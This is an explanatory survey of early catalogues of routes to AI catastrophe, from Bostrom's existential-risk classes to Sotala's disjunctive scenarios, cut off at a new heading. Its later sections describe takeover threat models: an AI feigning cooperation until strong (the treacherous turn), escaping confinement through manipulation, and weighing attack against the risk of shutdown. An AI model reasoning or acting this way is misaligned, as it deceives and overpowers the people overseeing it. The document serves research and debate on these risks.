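# Early catalogues of disjunctive pathways to AI catastrophe

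## What a catalogue of routes to AI catastrophe is

In the 2010s a small group of researchers wrote papers that list and sort the ways artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe. These catalogues include tables, diagrams and long prose surveys. They divide the general worry about AI into separate routes, each a chain of events that ends in disaster. Most of their authors hold that several routes exist and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

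The catalogues developed around one well-known scenario, which *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) sets out in five steps. First, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. Second, the seed AI improves itself repeatedly. Third, one or more AIs emerge that far exceed human intelligence. Fourth, those AIs gain enough of an advantage over humanity to dominate the world. Fifth, they use that advantage to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

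Critics complained that the case for AI risk fails if any one of its premises is false. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an essay on whether to donate to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that warned of this danger, calls the case "strongly conjunctive". It lists five premises about fast self-improvement: it is logically possible, it is physically possible, it is economically feasible, it is the default result of building a general AI, and people will develop such an AI quickly. The case is only as probable as all five being true together. Antimatter illustrates the gap between physical possibility and economic feasibility. According to the essay, half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb but take two billion years to produce. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made a similar complaint in a June 2011 interview, which *Is an Intelligence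 Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes. Karnofsky thought that many questionable things all had to be true for the institute's work to be useful.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) conceded to critics that the usual scenario is very specific and carries "lots of burdensome details". But it is only one scenario. An earlier series of blog posts, which Sotala opened with *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, had already argued that the danger consists of multiple pathways, each of which could be sufficient by itself.

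Other catalogues had different starting points. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, wanted to move beyond the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel, which he called probably the least likely path. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, thought public debate had focused on two extremes, unemployment and a superintelligent AI fixated on a random goal.

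### Chains and alternatives

A conjunctive argument holds only if every step in it holds. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI to become superintelligent, then escape, then take over, and each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A fourth step at 50% would reduce it to 6.25%.

A disjunctive argument has the form "A or B or C could happen, and any one would be enough". Suppose there are three separate routes, each with a 12.5% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 33%.

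Criticism also affects the two forms differently. Showing that one step of the chain is impossible reduces the 12.5% to zero, but showing that one of the three routes is impossible reduces the 33% only to about 23%. This is why the disjunctive form appeals to people worried about AI, and why the catalogues matter to the question of overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause and removing one does not prevent it.

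EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its conditions, and a disjunction is never less probable than any of its conditions. This holds however the routes are related, but the 33% figure requires them to be independent, which real routes to catastrophe may not be.

If any one of several routes is enough for disaster, avoiding disaster means closing all of them, as Sotala concluded in the blog posts. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, had described the same problem with arguments that a technology is no threat to human survival because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could be fatal.

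Yudkowsky also reported evidence that people judge both forms badly. They tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90%, will all occur, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events at 10% will occur. (If the events are independent, the answers are about 48% and 52%.) Added detail makes the overestimate worse. At a congress on forecasting, one set of professional analysts estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another set estimated the probability of both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures, although the combination cannot be more probable than the break alone. Both sides of the AI dispute can use these findings, because people probably overestimate the likelihood of a vivid story of escape and takeover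 and underestimate the likelihood that at least one of a dry list of alternatives will occur.

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* raises a serious objection to the contrast itself. In its example, Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. The prediction looks safe in that form, but fragile when restated as a list of requirements: she must have money, she must need something, and the supermarket must be open. The essay argues that the disjunctive case for AI risk leaves its shared requirements unstated, above all that general AI is possible and that it would improve itself explosively. If the three routes above all depend on one further premise with a 50% chance, and the 12.5% figures already assume that premise, the total falls from 33% to about 16%.

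The objection works against anyone who treats the word "disjunctive" as an argument in itself. It works less well against the several catalogues that include routes without explosive self-improvement. One reader replied to the essay that the dichotomy is false, because logic lets us rewrite any combination of conditions in conjunctive or disjunctive form. The EA Forum entry likewise treats both forms as simplifications, since a disaster might follow if A and B are both true, or if C is.

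None of the percentages above comes from a catalogue. Barrett and Baum did not try to put numbers on their model, because many of the quantities are so uncertain, and Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probability of each risk to future work. A long list of routes can show that refuting one story is not enough to dismiss the risk, but it cannot by itself show that the total risk is high, since ten routes with a probability of one in a million each add up to only about one in a hundred thousand.

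### The shared vocabulary

The catalogues share most of their terms. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. A program that could learn chess, then contract law, then plumbing design would be an AGI, while a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is narrow AI.

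The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It would outdo the best mathematician, the best general and the best salesman, each at their own work. Barrett and Baum use a stricter definition, which requires the AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

A *takeoff* is an AI's rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, this happens too fast for people to intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger, following Yudkowsky, speak of days or weeks. For example, an AI might match its programmers at the start of a month and far surpass all of humanity by the end. In a soft takeoff, the rise is slow enough for people to respond. It might take several decades, with engineers able to study each generation of systems before building the next.

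*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such a lead depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* argues that raw superiority is not enough even against a weaker opponent. If a hundred leading scientists and strategists were sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns, it argues, the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition. World domination is harder to achieve than mass destruction, so Sotala later introduced a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage".

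Two terms describe how bad the result is. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk *catastrophic* if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. Sotala gives the example of an AI that acts too early, with a plan that kills "merely" hundreds of millions. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem, and that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A conventional world war would be terrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover.

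The catalogues do not all use the same threshold. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "existential" for human extinction only. Turchin and Denkenberger count an outcome as catastrophic only if it ends in extinction or the end of civilization, so the AI that kills hundreds of millions and then fails might not qualify for their catalogue, though it would for Sotala's. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, except that they assume humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not a catastrophe in itself, which they acknowledge many people would dispute.

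### The authors and their institutions

The standard story comes mainly from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI, and that it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought the arguments together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

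Sotala worked at MIRI when he wrote the survey with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The Foundational Research Institute, which aimed to reduce suffering in the long-term future, then funded Sotala's work on disjunctive scenarios. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Denkenberger's co-author, Alexey Turchin, worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation. Turchin published two lists of AI failures in July 2015, before Yampolskiy's paper appeared.

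These people knew one another's work well. Yampolskiy thanks Baum, Barrett and Turchin for comments on a draft, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and Baum for ideas. Barrett and Baum took many of their proposed safeguards from Sotala and Yampolskiy. Sotala's main catalogue appeared in a book that Yampolskiy edited, according to Sotala's list of *Academic Papers*. Their agreement that many routes exist is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

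### Causes, intermediate events and outcomes

A catalogue can sort the causes of a catastrophe, the events that follow from them, or the outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates the three with an example. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction.

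Yampolskiy's taxonomy sorts AI systems by what made them dangerous and by whether this happened before or after deployment. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification by cause. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the 2018 book chapter summarized in that year's blog post, covers the stages between cause and outcome, namely how an AI might gain dangerous abilities and how it might come to act on its own. Bostrom's 2002 paper covers every kind of existential risk, with AI as one item among many, and sorts them by outcome, for instance by whether humanity dies out suddenly or survives with its potential permanently blocked.

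The number of routes in a catalogue depends partly on how it sorts them. Suppose a saboteur gives one AI dangerous goals and a careless programmer gives them to another. A catalogue sorted by cause would list two routes. But if both AIs must escape the same kind of confinement before they can do harm, a catalogue sorted by intermediate events would list only one, and sound confinement would stop both AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger count several dozen scenarios and suggest that this large number is evidence of more that nobody has yet imagined. They may be right, but their count depends partly on how finely they divide the possibilities.

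Barrett and Baum handle the problem most explicitly. They use a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants. It starts from the catastrophe and works back through the events and conditions that could produce it, marking where all of them must occur together and where any one is enough. The table gives the date and sorting principle of each main catalogue.

| Catalogue | Date | Sorting principle |
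|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2002 | Final outcome for humanity |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2015 (online December 2014) | Type of response to the risk |
| Yampolskiy | 2015 | Cause of the danger, and stage at which it arises |
| Barrett and Baum | 2017 (preprint April 2016) | Logical combination of events and conditions |
| Sotala | 2018 | Intermediate events in an AI's rise to power |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | 2018 | Power of the AI, and the agent responsible |

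## AI in lists of existential risks before 2010

AI first appeared in the study of global catastrophe as one entry on general lists of threats to humanity. Burden and colleagues describe most thought about human-level AI until the turn of the millennium as "extremely speculative". The lists' compilers mainly wanted to compare very different kinds of danger.

Of four works for general readers published between 1996 and 2004, three discussed AI only briefly. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie surveyed many ways humanity could die out and gave thinking machines a few pages. He worried, among other things, that computers might replace people and turn out not to be conscious. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave machines much more weight in his magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology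 (building machines at the scale of molecules) because the products of all three might copy themselves out of control. Joy wrote that intelligent robots might outcompete humans, or that people might drift into depending on machines they could no longer switch off. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, but discussed superintelligent machines only briefly. The judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism, and covered superintelligent robots in a short passage.

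### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks gave AI a more prominent place. Three of its four classes of risk depend on the idea of "posthumanity", a society whose members have far greater abilities and much longer lives because of technology. Bostrom regarded never reaching such a society as a disaster in itself.

| Class | Definition | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden accident or deliberate act of destruction | Badly programmed superintelligence |
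| Crunches | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | A footnote only |
| Shrieks | Humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by an uploaded mind; flawed superintelligence; a world regime that controls the first superintelligence |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value | Values eroded by evolution among uploads and machines |

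Bostrom ranked the eleven bangs roughly by how likely each was to cause extinction, though only as a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down, and one place ahead of an engineered virus. In this scenario, programmers mistakenly give the AI goals that lead it to annihilate humanity, for example by making a subgoal its supreme goal. Bostrom describes an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device. The people who asked wanted the solution for the sake of something else, but the AI treats it as its supreme goal and has no reason to spare them.

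The first shriek involves an upload, a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. Engineers could make an upload more intelligent by running it faster, adding hardware or improving its design. Beyond some point it might improve itself, with each smarter version better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everybody else stayed at roughly human level, and it could then prevent anyone else from uploading. The future would reflect the preferences of a single egoist. The next entry, flawed superintelligence, is one sentence long and differs from the bang only in its outcome, since in both a badly programmed AI takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The third entry requires no programming error. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals and impose the group's values on the world.

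AI is absent from the main list of crunches. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and doubted that it belonged there. The AI would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, or else the outcome would be a shriek. (Bostrom wrote "whimper" in the footnote, apparently a slip for "crunch".)

In the whimper scenario, uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources, so they could evolve far faster than humans. The activities that people value might not be the most productive ones, and those who spent resources on what Bostrom called "hobbies" would compete badly against those who didn't. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned and only their share of total resources would shrink. Otherwise, they might die out.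 This scenario doesn't require anyone to program an AI badly or a single AI to seize power. Bostrom developed the argument further in a 2004 essay.

One technology could thus lead to several kinds of outcome, but the routes to them are not independent. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies that did not would outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But the shrieks describe a singleton with bad values, so a world that unites under one authority to escape the whimper becomes more exposed to a shriek. This matters for overdetermination because avoiding one outcome can make another more likely, and multiplying separate probabilities together ignores that connection.

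Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster from all the listed causes below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for AI. He also treated superintelligence as a possible remedy. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that developing it early could help with policy and speed up defenses against nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

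Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that would make a good film. In another footnote, he wrote that a conventional war of extermination between humans and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

### Yudkowsky's kinds of failure

An early list devoted entirely to AI was written as a joke. *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003) lists 28 things that could happen when players of a role-playing game try to build a benevolent AI and fail badly. Players roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total. On a 3, the AI grants every spoken request literally, whether or not the speaker meant it as a wish. On a 5, it obeys the will of the majority, but counts animals, plants and complex machines as voters. On a 7, it treats each person as that person expects it to, regardless of what they want. The two most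 likely totals, each with a probability of 7.5%, are 16, where the AI explodes and injures people within 30 meters, and 17, where nothing seems to happen.

In the entry for 22, the AI has been conscious throughout its development, and what its programmers took for simple negative feedback was unbearable suffering. To understand society, it has also imagined a thousand times as many conscious people as have ever lived, and each died when the AI stopped imagining them. Writers on s-risks later discussed such possibilities seriously.

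The table is evidence that Yudkowsky saw many ways to get an AI's goals wrong. It is weaker evidence of many separate routes to disaster, since most entries assume that the AI has already become powerful enough to remake the world. If no AI could gain that power, most of the listed disasters could not happen.

Yudkowsky treated the subject seriously in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft that there appeared to be no major works on the topic to cite. The chapter divides failed attempts at friendly AI into two overlapping categories. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders build the wrong thing, so even success would not benefit humanity.

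Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army that he admitted might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

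Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to pursue it as their basic goal. While weak, such an AI could produce smiles only by doing useful things for people, so it would seem safe. Once powerful, it might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces satisfied its goal just as well, and fill the galaxy with them.

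Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that the AI in the smiley-face example is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. This is a fair criticism of the example if the AI is making an error of recognition, but the wider worry remains, because an AI could know what its builders meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Yudkowsky's chapter had already made this point, explaining that the code is the AI itself, not a set of instructions that the AI receives and checks for mistakes.

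To illustrate philosophical failure, Yudkowsky imagined well-meaning programmers who build an AI to put their favorite political system, such as communism, into practice because they expect it to make people happier. Their mistake is to make communism the AI's fixed goal, when it was only a means to happiness. A general AI could correct a false belief about astronomy, but evidence that communism made people miserable would not change what it did if communism was its goal.

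Yudkowsky also sorted strategies for reducing the risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group refuses to take part. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to cooperate, such as most of a legislature or most countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky usually preferred local strategies because he thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but vastly easier than changing global politics.

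Which strategy can work depends on how powerful a single AI can become. If many friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones, a majoritarian strategy might be enough, perhaps with laws requiring researchers to publish their safety plans. If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would determine everyone's future, one careful project could in principle be enough, but it would have to succeed on the first attempt. Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and planned mainly for the second case.

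In the worst case, any single AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs appears. If each new AI independently has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one of the first hundred is fatal is about 63%. Only a strategy that everyone followed could prevent this, and he considered the situation hopeless but unlikely.

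### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* program held a conference in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey that went round among the participants. It asked for their best guesses at the chance that each of several kinds of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are some of the median answers:

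| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI tied with nanotechnology weapons for the highest median estimate of extinction risk, although the respondents thought most of the other listed disasters were more likely to kill a million people. The median for natural pandemics falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction. The median for AI falls only by half over the same range, and it is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. The respondents apparently expected that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

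The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, nearly four times the highest figure for any single cause. A disjunctive argument predicts this pattern, but the survey is poor evidence for the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give an outcome a higher total probability when it is divided into separate items. The same bias could affect readers of any catalogue, since a longer list of routes may make catastrophe seem more likely without adding evidence.

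The survey had other limits. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They did not state how many people responded. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, and Bostrom (2013) acknowledged in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that they may not have been representative. Participants also disagreed about what to do, with some advising against funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology and others wanting crash programs to make sure that the right people controlled them.

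### One line among many

The question about AI asked only how many people superintelligent AI would kill. The answers therefore could not show whether a respondent had imagined a programming mistake or a dictator with an obedient AI. Even Bostrom (2009), in an essay on the future of humanity, gave AI a single sentence, after engineered viruses and nanotechnology weapons, and referred readers to Yudkowsky.

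Yudkowsky's chapter was an exception because it described how an AI might gain physical power. In its example, the AI learns to design proteins, orders the molecules from commercial laboratories and uses them to start building molecular machinery, perhaps within a week. This was one fast route, which Yudkowsky presented as a guess.

The other entries suffered less from being short. In his paragraph on asteroids, Bostrom writes that an object would probably have to be more than a kilometer across to cause human extinction, that objects of at least a kilometer hit the Earth about once in half a million years, and that a rocket with a nuclear bomb could divert one. He gives no comparable detail in the entry on badly programmed superintelligence, where he simply assumes that the AI's "enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power" to annihilate humanity.

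## Sotala's disjunctive scenarios: how an AI could become dangerous enough

Kaj Sotala tried to explain how an AI would gain the power to cause a catastrophe, which the earlier lists had mostly assumed. Sotala gave a conference talk on pathways to dangerous AI in 2010, returned to the subject in blog posts in 2016 and 2017, and brought the material together in the 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. The chapter later appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024).

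According to the chapter, most arguments for AI risk combine a capability claim, that an AI could become capable enough to seriously harm human well-being, with a value claim, that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. Sotala analyzes only the capability claim and refers readers to Barrett and Baum for the value claim. Barrett and Baum's model had covered one form of the capability claim, in which an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world. Sotala wanted to include weaker AIs and slower routes, and described scenarios along five dimensions. Each scenario takes one value from each row of this table.

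| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Level of strategic advantage | Decisive; major |
| Capability at which the AI turns against humans | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Hardware overhang; speed explosion; intelligence explosion; collective takeoff; gradual shift in power; a crucial capability in biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else |
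| Way of gaining autonomy | Escape by social manipulation or through a technical weakness; release for economic, criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or out of confidence in the AI's weakness or in its values; control in practice despite confinement |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

### Major strategic advantage

Sotala thought that a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world completely, was too strong a requirement. An AI could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world, for example by launching an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. Sotala therefore defined a *major strategic advantage* as any lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to put the world at risk of a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more.

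The lower threshold also changes which defenses are good enough. A government that could shut down a hostile AI within a week would prevent it from ruling the world, but a pandemic the AI released on the first day would keep spreading. Even a failed attack could weaken institutions and make international planning harder, leaving people less able to control the next dangerous AI.

Sotala accepted that there was good reason to study the decisive case, because defenses that work against an AI capable of world domination should usually work against a weaker one. But a reader who finds world domination very unlikely may then dismiss all work on AI safety as irrelevant. Sotala concluded that a major advantage is much more likely than a decisive one. It must be at least as likely, since any AI that could dominate the world could also cause a catastrophe, but Sotala gave no estimate to show that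 it is much more likely.

Other writers used the term for a different purpose. *Narrow AI Nanny* cites it in proposing that people use AI short of superintelligence to gain a strategic advantage, and then stop anyone from building a superintelligent one.

### When an AI would turn against people

Bostrom had argued that a hostile AI would probably wait. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a world where driverless trucks sometimes crash and military drones sometimes kill civilians. As the systems become smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better and better, so they let it out. But Bostrom warns that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". In what he calls the *treacherous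 turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

The AI need not be trying to survive. If it expects its builders to give similar goals to a successor, it might accept being shut down, or even malfunction in a way that misleads the engineers into trusting the next system. It also need not plan any deception at the start. Like the AI in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might be useful only until it found a shortcut. In Bostrom's version, the shortcut is to put electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

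Carl Shulman had already asked when attacking would be worth the risk to an AI that might lose. Sotala presents Shulman's simplified model as an inequality. If P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome, a rational AI attacks when:

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

If an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 40, it will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. An AI with modest wants, which people could satisfy almost completely, might value cooperation at 95 and attack only if it was more than 95% sure of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, therefore suggested building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible promises that reduce what an AI could gain by fighting. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied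 AI preferences* later took up a similar idea. It also warns that if developers instead punish the misbehavior they catch, each round may leave them with an AI that hides better or waits longer.

How much an AI gains from cooperating depends heavily on whether it expects people to switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in any period, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it. A takeover that ends the threat is worth 99 units minus what the AI loses in the fight, so the AI takes over if it would lose less than about 49 units.

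Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and if attacking itself lost the AI nothing and failure were worth zero, the same AI would do better by attacking only if its chance of success were above about 51%. But if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown in every period, cooperation would be worth only about 2 units, and a 2% chance of success would be enough. This supports Sotala's warning that threatening an AI with destruction might provoke an attack it would not otherwise risk.

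Rival AIs can have the same effect. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance in a year if no other AI had taken over first. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that another AI will, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now. Sotala used this reasoning to question whether an AI would always wait for a decisive advantage. An AI might also have a smaller aim than world domination, such as gaining enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

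An early attack like this would probably fail. It might kill many people, but it would also reveal the danger, which Bostrom's patient AI would avoid doing. The argument assumes that AIs treat each other as competitors and cannot reach an agreement. Saklakov notes that two hostile AIs might either compete or join forces against humans.

An AI's goals also affect how capable it must be before an attack makes sense. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) compared an AI that calculates digits of pi with one that maximizes the happiness of people now alive. The pi calculator could destroy civilization to remove a possible threat, but the happiness maximizer would need a takeover that killed few people, which probably takes more skill. An AI that valued human happiness in general might instead kill everyone and create happy people in simulations. Even an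 AI with no concern for humans has reason not to attack while it depends on them, because it gains nothing from a war that shuts down the power stations it runs on. A weapon that spares those power stations therefore makes an attack more attractive.

The chapter adds circumstances that would make retaliation less of a deterrent. The AI might have human allies, control an organization that nobody could attack without enormous damage to bystanders, or be able to hide. Sotala also warned against relying on any such calculation, since an AI could be highly capable and still irrational in some respects.

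### Three forms of hard takeoff

Sotala's blog series began with three ways an AI could gain power too fast for people to react, all taken from the earlier survey with Yampolskiy.

In a *hardware overhang*, computers become more powerful than the human brain before anyone knows how to use that power for general intelligence. Once somebody finds the right algorithm, cheap existing machines can run thousands or millions of copies of the AI. Each copy might be no smarter than a person, but together they could carry out coordinated operations on a huge scale. An overhang can also appear after the first AI exists. If the AI initially needs a whole supercomputer and programmers make it a thousand times more efficient, the same supercomputer can run a thousand copies. Sotala gives the example of programs that learned to play Atari games, where a 2015 method used specialized graphics chips and a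 method from a year later got better results on a standard processor with less training time.

In a *speed explosion*, an AI that thinks at human speed designs faster hardware, moves onto it, and needs less time to design the next generation. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each generation runs twice as fast as the one before. The second redesign then takes one year, the third takes six months, and even an endless series would finish within four years. Sotala expected physical limits to stop the process eventually, but by then AIs might do most tasks far faster than people.

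The four-year figure leaves out the time needed to build the machines. A designer that thinks faster does not speed up the factories, so a rapid speed explosion requires factories that need few human workers. Sotala thought such factories might exist by the time someone builds an AGI. Protecting them from hackers would help, but an AI with enough money could order the hardware on the open market.

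In an *intelligence explosion*, an AI designs a successor that is qualitatively smarter, not just faster, and that successor designs a still smarter one. A common objection is that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the world far ahead, because small uncertainties multiply. Sotala agreed that even a superintelligence could not plan a complete world conquest in advance. But experts at most games cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move either, and they still beat novices because they respond better as the game develops.

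That is a good answer to the objection about prediction, but it doesn't show that repeated self-improvement would be fast. In a comment on one of the posts, Vadim Kosoy pointed out that nobody knows the laws that determine how intelligence scales.

The three forms can reinforce one another. Faster AIs could find better algorithms sooner, and better algorithms could let the same hardware run more copies. Because the forms are linked, one obstacle can hold back all three. A lasting shortage of computer chips, for example, would make an overhang less likely and could slow both kinds of explosion.

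### Collective takeoff and the gradual shift of power

A takeoff might also involve a community of AIs. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala 2017) started from an argument by the writer Magnus Vinding against the idea that a single AI could outgrow humanity. Vinding observed that thirty humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. He argued that human power comes from millions of people sharing knowledge and dividing up work, so an AI with the intelligence of one person would be far weaker than society and would do better to trade with people than to fight them.

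J. Storrs Hall accepted the argument about trade but thought that a takeoff could still follow. To a digital mind thinking a thousand times faster than a person, an hour of human work would feel like a wait of about a month and a half. It would therefore prefer to deal with other digital minds, and eventually the AIs might trade almost entirely among themselves. In Hall's scenario, the AI community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, more than tripling every year. The community could become able to dominate the world without any single AI doing so.

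Vinding also replied that much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running is unwritten, such as how to turn the right handles on an oil rig, and that AIs could acquire it only by long trial and error. Sotala answered that such knowledge is largely pattern recognition, at which AI was improving quickly. DeepMind's software had recently made power use at Google's data centers 15% more efficient, although engineers had already optimized the centers heavily. He added that businesses would install more sensors to collect whatever data their AIs lacked.

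One reader objected that manufacturing and transport are too slow for a takeoff in minutes or days, and that it might take decades. Sotala's answer to Vinding doesn't resolve this objection, because an AI that knows how to run a factory would still have to wait for materials to arrive.

A *gradual shift in power* requires no takeoff. Firms replace workers with machines when the machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate. The remaining tasks need flexibility, so each round of automation increases the reward for building more general AI. Sotala feared that simple systems would receive upgrades and new responsibilities until they controlled large parts of society. An AI that had gained power this way could later go through a hard takeoff from a much stronger position.

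### Crucial capabilities

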